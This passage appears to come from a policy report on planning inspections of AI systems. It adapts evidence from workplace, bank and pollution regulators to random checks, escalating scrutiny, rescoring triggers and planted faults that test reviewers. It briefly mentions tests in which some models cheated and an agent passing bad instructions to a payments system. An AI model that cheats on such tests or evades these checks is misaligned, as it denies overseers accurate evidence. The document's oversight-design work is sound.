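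Estimates of a failure's harm should include any failures it causes in other systems. If an agent rated low-risk passes a bad instruction to a payments system, an incident database may record only the payments failure. A reviewer would then strengthen the payments system without changing the agent's rating. Recording where each incident started, as well as where the damage occurred, would prevent this.

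The regulator would also need to account for the effect of the reviews. If high-tier systems fail 10% of the time after a review that halves their risk, they would fail 20% of the time without it. Comparing the high tier's recorded failure rate with that of an unreviewed tier therefore understates how dangerous the high tier would be if reviewers moved elsewhere.

Small numbers will make these estimates imprecise. If 200 low-tier systems run for a year without a serious failure, the annual failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, three times the rate in the worked example. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.5% would take about 600 independent system-years without a failure. Products that share a model are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated products.

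Rare, severe failures are even harder to measure. Suppose 99 out of 100 low-tier failures each cause 0.01 units of harm and the other causes 10, where a typical high-tier failure causes 1. The average is then about 0.11, which would make the low tier in the worked example slightly more harmful than the high tier. But a regulator that studied 50 low-tier failures would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the severe ones, in which case it would estimate the average harm at 0.01.

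Complaints and incident reports cannot supply all of this evidence. They omit failures that nobody noticed, and people have little reason to look for trouble in a system rated low-risk. If the FDA had counted known contamination cases at factories it had never inspected, it would have found none at the eye-drop factory until patients fell ill.

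## Using random and repeat inspections to correct the ranking

The simplest way to learn how many dangerous systems are in the low tier is to inspect systems at random, regardless of their scores. This takes hours away from systems that look more dangerous, so a team needs to know how much it can learn from a given number of inspections.

### What targeting alone leaves unknown

A team that reviews only its highest-ranked systems can correct risk scores that are too high, but not ones that are too low. Suppose it has 40 systems in its top tier and 1,000 in its low tier, and 20 of the low-tier systems have serious faults. Reviewers can lower a top-tier system's score when they find nothing wrong with it, but they never review the 20 faulty systems, so those scores stay too low. If they find serious faults in ten of the 40 top-tier systems, the ranking looks good, but they would see the same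 results if 200 low-tier systems were faulty instead of 20. More targeted reviews do not help much, because they cover only systems that already looked suspicious.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces, has used injury rates to choose which firms to inspect. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, this led inspectors to many firms that were fully compliant, and it missed firms that reported their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet caused grave harm. Targeting AI agents by past incidents would likewise miss an agent that has a dangerous permission but has not yet misused it.

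OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) sends inspectors mainly to workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but it adds a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates to test whether their reports are accurate. Another random sample covers employers that sent no report, so that they can't avoid inspection by not reporting. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, low-rate workplaces under the 2023 version get a walk-through and a records check, which can expand into a full inspection. An AI team could likewise start each random check with a brief review and expand it only if needed.

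### How many systems to draw

If a team draws n systems by lot from N, of which F are faulty, the chance that it draws at least one faulty system is

1 − [(N − F) / N] × [(N − F − 1) / (N − 1)] × … (n factors)

Each factor is the chance that the next system is sound, given that all the earlier ones were. The table uses the example above, with N = 1,000 and F = 20, and assumed times of 20 hours for a random check and 800 hours for a deep review of a top-tier system.

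| Random checks | Chance of drawing a faulty system | Faulty systems drawn, on average | Hours | Deep reviews given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.5% | 0.4 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 64.5% | 1 | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 88.1% | 2 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 96.3% | 3 | 3,000 | 3.75 |
| 300 | 99.9% | 6 | 6,000 | 7.5 |

For the 36-person team in the earlier examples, 150 random checks take about 9% of the hours available for cases, but would include only three of the 20 faulty systems in an average year. Random inspection can measure the low tier, but to find every faulty system, a team has to do something more with the results.

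An inspection can select a faulty system and still miss the fault. If a 20-hour check catches 60% of serious faults, the chance of finding at least one falls to 46% with 50 checks and 85% with 150.

Small samples also give rough estimates. A team that finds three faulty systems in a sample of 150 would estimate that the tier contains 20, but the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 55. If the team finds none in 150, the tier could still contain as many as 18, and if it finds none in 50, as many as 56. These ranges use a 95% confidence level and assume that the checks catch every faulty system they examine.

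The team can do better by giving some systems a higher chance of selection, as long as every system has some chance and the team records it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 systems are new and nobody has examined them. The team randomly checks 50 of these and 100 of the other 900, so the chances are one in two and one in nine. To estimate the total number of faulty systems, it weights each one it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it finds two faulty new systems and one faulty older one, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 13. This estimate is unbiased for the whole tier, even though the team checks a larger share of the new systems.

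### Deterring neglect

Random inspection can also reduce faults in systems that nobody inspects. A developer that cares only about money will fix a fault before an inspection if

cost of the fix < chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty

With 150 checks among 1,000 systems and a 60% chance of detection, the developer faces a 9% chance of being caught each year, so the penalty has to be at least 11 times the cost of the fix to deter violations. With 50 checks, it has to be 33 times the cost. Random checks at these rates will deter little unless penalties are large or developers fear bad publicity.

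A developer that knows the inspection date can prepare a special version for the inspector, so reviewers should choose the system shortly before the check and test the version that customers are using that day.

### Surprise inspections at Italian banks

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studies unannounced inspections of small Italian mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Each year Italy's central bank, the Bank of Italy, set aside about 148 banks that had passed its standard tests. The remaining 143 or so had more bad loans and less capital. The Bank ranked them with a confidential algorithm, and the number it inspected depended on how many inspectors were available in each region. On average, it inspected 77 a year.

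The researchers argue that chance effectively decided which eligible banks got an inspection, because the ranking depended mostly on factors such as location and organisation. Inspected and uninspected banks looked alike before the inspections. The argument is plausible, but the researchers never saw the algorithm or the ranks of the uninspected banks.

In the first quarter after an inspection, banks increased the loans they classified as non-performing by about 3.6% and their provisions for losses by about 3.8%, compared with eligible banks that were not inspected. Some banks had evidently been reporting bad loans as good. Lending fell by 2.3%, entirely through reduced lending to struggling firms, and recovered within two years. Inspected banks also replaced board members more often and hired more internal control staff.

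This is good evidence that inspectors find things that companies leave out of their own reports, and it supports checking AI developers' declarations. But the lottery did not include the 148 banks that passed the first screen each year, so if some of those were hiding bad loans, neither the Bank of Italy nor the researchers would have found out this way. Supervisors also added about seven banks a year by hand, for example after a tip from a whistleblower.

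### Extra random inspections in Gujarat

The strongest evidence against relying on random inspection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's environmental regulator that doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator could not choose which factories received the extra visits, and compliance at those factories improved only slightly.

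The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. The regulator concentrated on the factories it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that the inspections it assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

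The threefold difference comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the small improvement in compliance. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most. Its judgement was much better than chance, but better monitoring would still have reduced emissions.

### The lottery among dangerous US workplaces

Each year, OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme put workplaces with high injury rates on two lists, the worst 3,500 or so and the next 7,000. When a local office could not visit every workplace on a list, OSHA's software randomly chose which ones the office would inspect.

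Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used that lottery to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample has about 16,000 entries from the 2001–2010 lists, and some workplaces appear in more than one year. An inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over five years, a 9% reduction.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. By choosing those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have produced up to $850 million in social value over the decade. To test whether OSHA could have done this at the time, they trained their models on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to later ones,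 and the results were similar.

The effect may be smaller than 9%. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 4% reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That estimate covers four years instead of five. It also doesn't adjust for later inspections at 24% of the comparison workplaces, which would make the effect look smaller. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $1,400 per injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one.

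### Where the three studies disagree

Duflo and colleagues found that inspectors who choose which factories to visit do far better than chance. Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA's targeting method left up to half the possible benefit unrealised. The results may differ partly because Gujarat's inspectors could use whatever they knew about a factory, while OSHA's lists relied on injury rates from two years earlier. Old injuries are a poor guide to present danger, and an inspection may change little at a workplace with a terrible record.

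The studies also used lotteries for different purposes. In Gujarat, the extra random visits were meant to reduce pollution but were an inefficient way to do it. In the US, the lottery produced the data researchers needed to design better targeting. If local offices had always picked the worst workplaces first, nobody could have separated the effect of an inspection from the reasons a workplace was chosen. A random inspection can be worth making even if it prevents less harm than a targeted one, because it improves the choice of later targets.

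None of these studies directly measures how many dangerous firms a ranking misses in its safest tier. The Italian and US lotteries covered only institutions that already looked risky, and Johnson and colleagues excluded the low-rate workplaces that OSHA had added to check its data. OSHA's own audits found little misreporting. The Gujarat study comes closest, because its extra visits reached factories the regulator would normally have ignored, and the results mostly supported the regulator's judgement. An AI team should expect its ranking to be less reliable, because the team has far less experience of what a dangerous system looks like. The evidence favours spending most hours on targeted reviews and a small, protected share on random ones.

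### More scrutiny for repeat offenders

Targeting can also change behaviour if a bad record leads to more inspections and higher penalties, because a developer then has a reason to avoid the first violation as well as the next one. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of this approach in US air pollution enforcement, which treats the worst violators more severely. In its model, ending the escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage constant without it would require fines to rise by 519%.

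Texas also considers who owns a plant. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) studies 7,379 plants under water pollution and hazardous waste rules. Each plant has a score based on its last five years of violations, and each owner's score is the average of its plants' scores. The state has a 28% chance of inspecting an average plant with a clean record in a given year, and a 44% chance if the plant and its owner both have very bad records.

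The researchers simulated a budget increase large enough to raise every plant's chance of inspection by ten percentage points. For firms with several plants, basing the extra inspections on each plant's own record lowered the cost of pollution, as the regulator weighs it, by 55% compared with untargeted inspections. Basing them on the owner's record lowered it by 76%. Most of the benefit came from deterrence, since a violation at one plant leads to more inspections at the owner's other plants, and much less came from learning which plants were likely to violate the rules.

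Gray Swan's cheating tests found very large differences between models from the same developer, so one model's faults may reveal little about another's. A rule that increases scrutiny of all a developer's products after a serious violation in one could still deter violations, provided the developer knows the rule in advance and believes the regulator will apply it.

Escalation creates two problems. First, reviewers find more faults where they look more often. If two systems are equally bad and each review has a 20% chance of finding a violation, a system reviewed four times a year will have, on average, four times as many recorded violations as a system reviewed once. A score should therefore use violations per review, and the random checks provide a fair comparison. Second, a developer may stop reporting its own mistakes if each report raises its score. A regulator can avoid this by escalating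 less for faults that the developer discloses and fixes on its own.

Bad scores also need to expire. Texas erases violations after five years, which is far too long for an AI product that changes every few months. Clearing a bad score after two clean reviews in a row might work better.

### Events that should trigger a new score

A team can keep its scores current by listing the events after which a system must be rescored immediately. No study seems to have tested such triggers for AI, so the thresholds in the table are only suggestions.

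| Event | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any change to the underlying model | Rerun saved tests; call a reviewer if results worsen |
| Growth in users | Ten times as many as at the last score | Rescore |
| New tools | Ability to spend money, delete data or contact outsiders | Move up a tier until reviewed |
| Incident | Any serious harm or near miss | Review the system and others that share its model |
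| New connections | Contact with another organisation's agents | Rescore the connected agents together |

The last event matters because it can leave the company unable to use some controls. For example, a company can shut down all its own agents but not a supplier's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates agents into those that one organisation governs, those that share a platform under agreed rules, and those on the open internet.

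Bank supervision offers some evidence that prompt, automated flags can work. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, studied actions that Brazil's central bank took after its monitoring software flagged a problem. In response, banks revealed inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and lent less to weaker borrowers.

Triggers add to the queue, so the team has to estimate how often each will occur. If 1,000 systems each get four model updates a year, spending an hour on every update would take 4,000 hours, more time than the 150 random checks take. Automated tests can handle most updates, and systems that share a model can share the results. The team also needs to move systems back down. If 50 low-tier systems move to the top tier each year and none return, a top tier of 40 will grow to 90 in the first year.

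Most triggers depend on developers reporting their own changes. During random checks, reviewers can test whether developers do this by comparing each system's actual model, tools and number of users with its entry in the register.

### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A random sample measures only the faults that reviewers find, so the team still has to estimate how many they miss. One method is to plant known faults in some cases and count how many the reviewers catch. For example, the team can restore a flaw that caused a past incident in a test copy of a system, then put the copy in the queue as an ordinary case. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests.

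The result can correct the estimate from the random checks:

estimated share faulty = share found faulty / share of planted faults caught

If reviewers find faults in three of 150 systems and catch 18 of 30 planted faults, the estimated fault rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, or from 20 faulty systems to 33. With only 30 tests, the true catch rate could be from 41% to 77%. The correction also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Obvious plants would inflate the reviewers' catch rate, as the coding experiment described earlier suggests.

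Planted faults could also measure how much worse reviewers become when they are busy, which the research on overload has left open. A team would need about 80 tests in busy weeks and 80 in quiet ones to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. That is too many for long reviews but easy for approvals of an agent's actions, which take a minute or two each. The team would have to ensure that a planted action cannot do real damage if someone approves it.

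For long reviews, the team can have a second person repeat a finished review without seeing the first reviewer's findings. Suppose the first reviewer reports 12 faults, the second reports 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first list, so the second list probably contains about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two reviewers together found 16. If they ran similar tests, they probably missed some of the same faults, and the true total is probably higher.

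### A sample year

The plan below is for an imaginary team of 36 reviewers with 32,400 hours for cases, 40 top-tier systems and 1,000 low-tier ones.

| Work | Cases | Hours per case | Total hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: deep reviews in the top tier | 23 | 800 | 18,400 | 57% |
| Random: checks in the low tier | 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 9% |
| Follow-up: return visits after serious findings | 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 5% |
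| Follow-up: reviews after a trigger | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 4% |
| Follow-up: second reviews of finished cases | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Follow-up: planted faults | 30 | 20 | 600 | 2% |
| Unassigned, for incidents and surges | – | – | 6,600 | 20% |

At this rate, each top-tier system gets a deep review about every 21 months. The team fills most of the 23 places by ranking, but could fill the last few by lot among systems with similar scores. This would sacrifice little, and over several years it would show whether reviewed systems have fewer incidents than similar ones that were not selected.

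The plan is still very uneven. A top-tier system gets an average of 460 hours of deep reviews a year, while a low-tier system gets an average of three hours of random checks, a ratio of about 150 to one. Eisenbach and colleagues found a ratio of only a little over three between the riskiest and safest banks of similar size. Part of the difference is justified because most low-tier AI systems are presumably much smaller than the top-tier ones. But 850 of the 1,000 low-tier systems will go a year without a random check.

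The team should set aside the hours for random checks at the start of the year, because they are the easiest to cut when a launch or an incident needs people. It can then use the results to revise how it divides its hours between random checks and deep reviews. Suppose the 150 random checks find three faulty systems, at 1,000 hours each, and the 23 deep reviews find six, at about 3,100 hours each. The team should then keep its current division only if a fault in the top tier does at least three times as much harm as one in the low tier. If the random checks find nine faulty systems instead, a top-tier fault would have to do about nine times as much harm. The fairest comparison uses only the last few deep reviews on the list, since those are the ones the team would give up.

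Nearly every number in the plan is an assumption. The staff of 36 matches one press count of the AI Office's safety unit, but the hours they have for cases, the number of systems in each tier, the length of each kind of review, the number of follow-up cases, the 2% fault rate and the 60% catch rate are invented. The team can learn the review times from its own time records within a few months. The planted faults will give it a first estimate of the catch rate within a year, but it will need several years of random checks to estimate the low tier's fault rate precisely.
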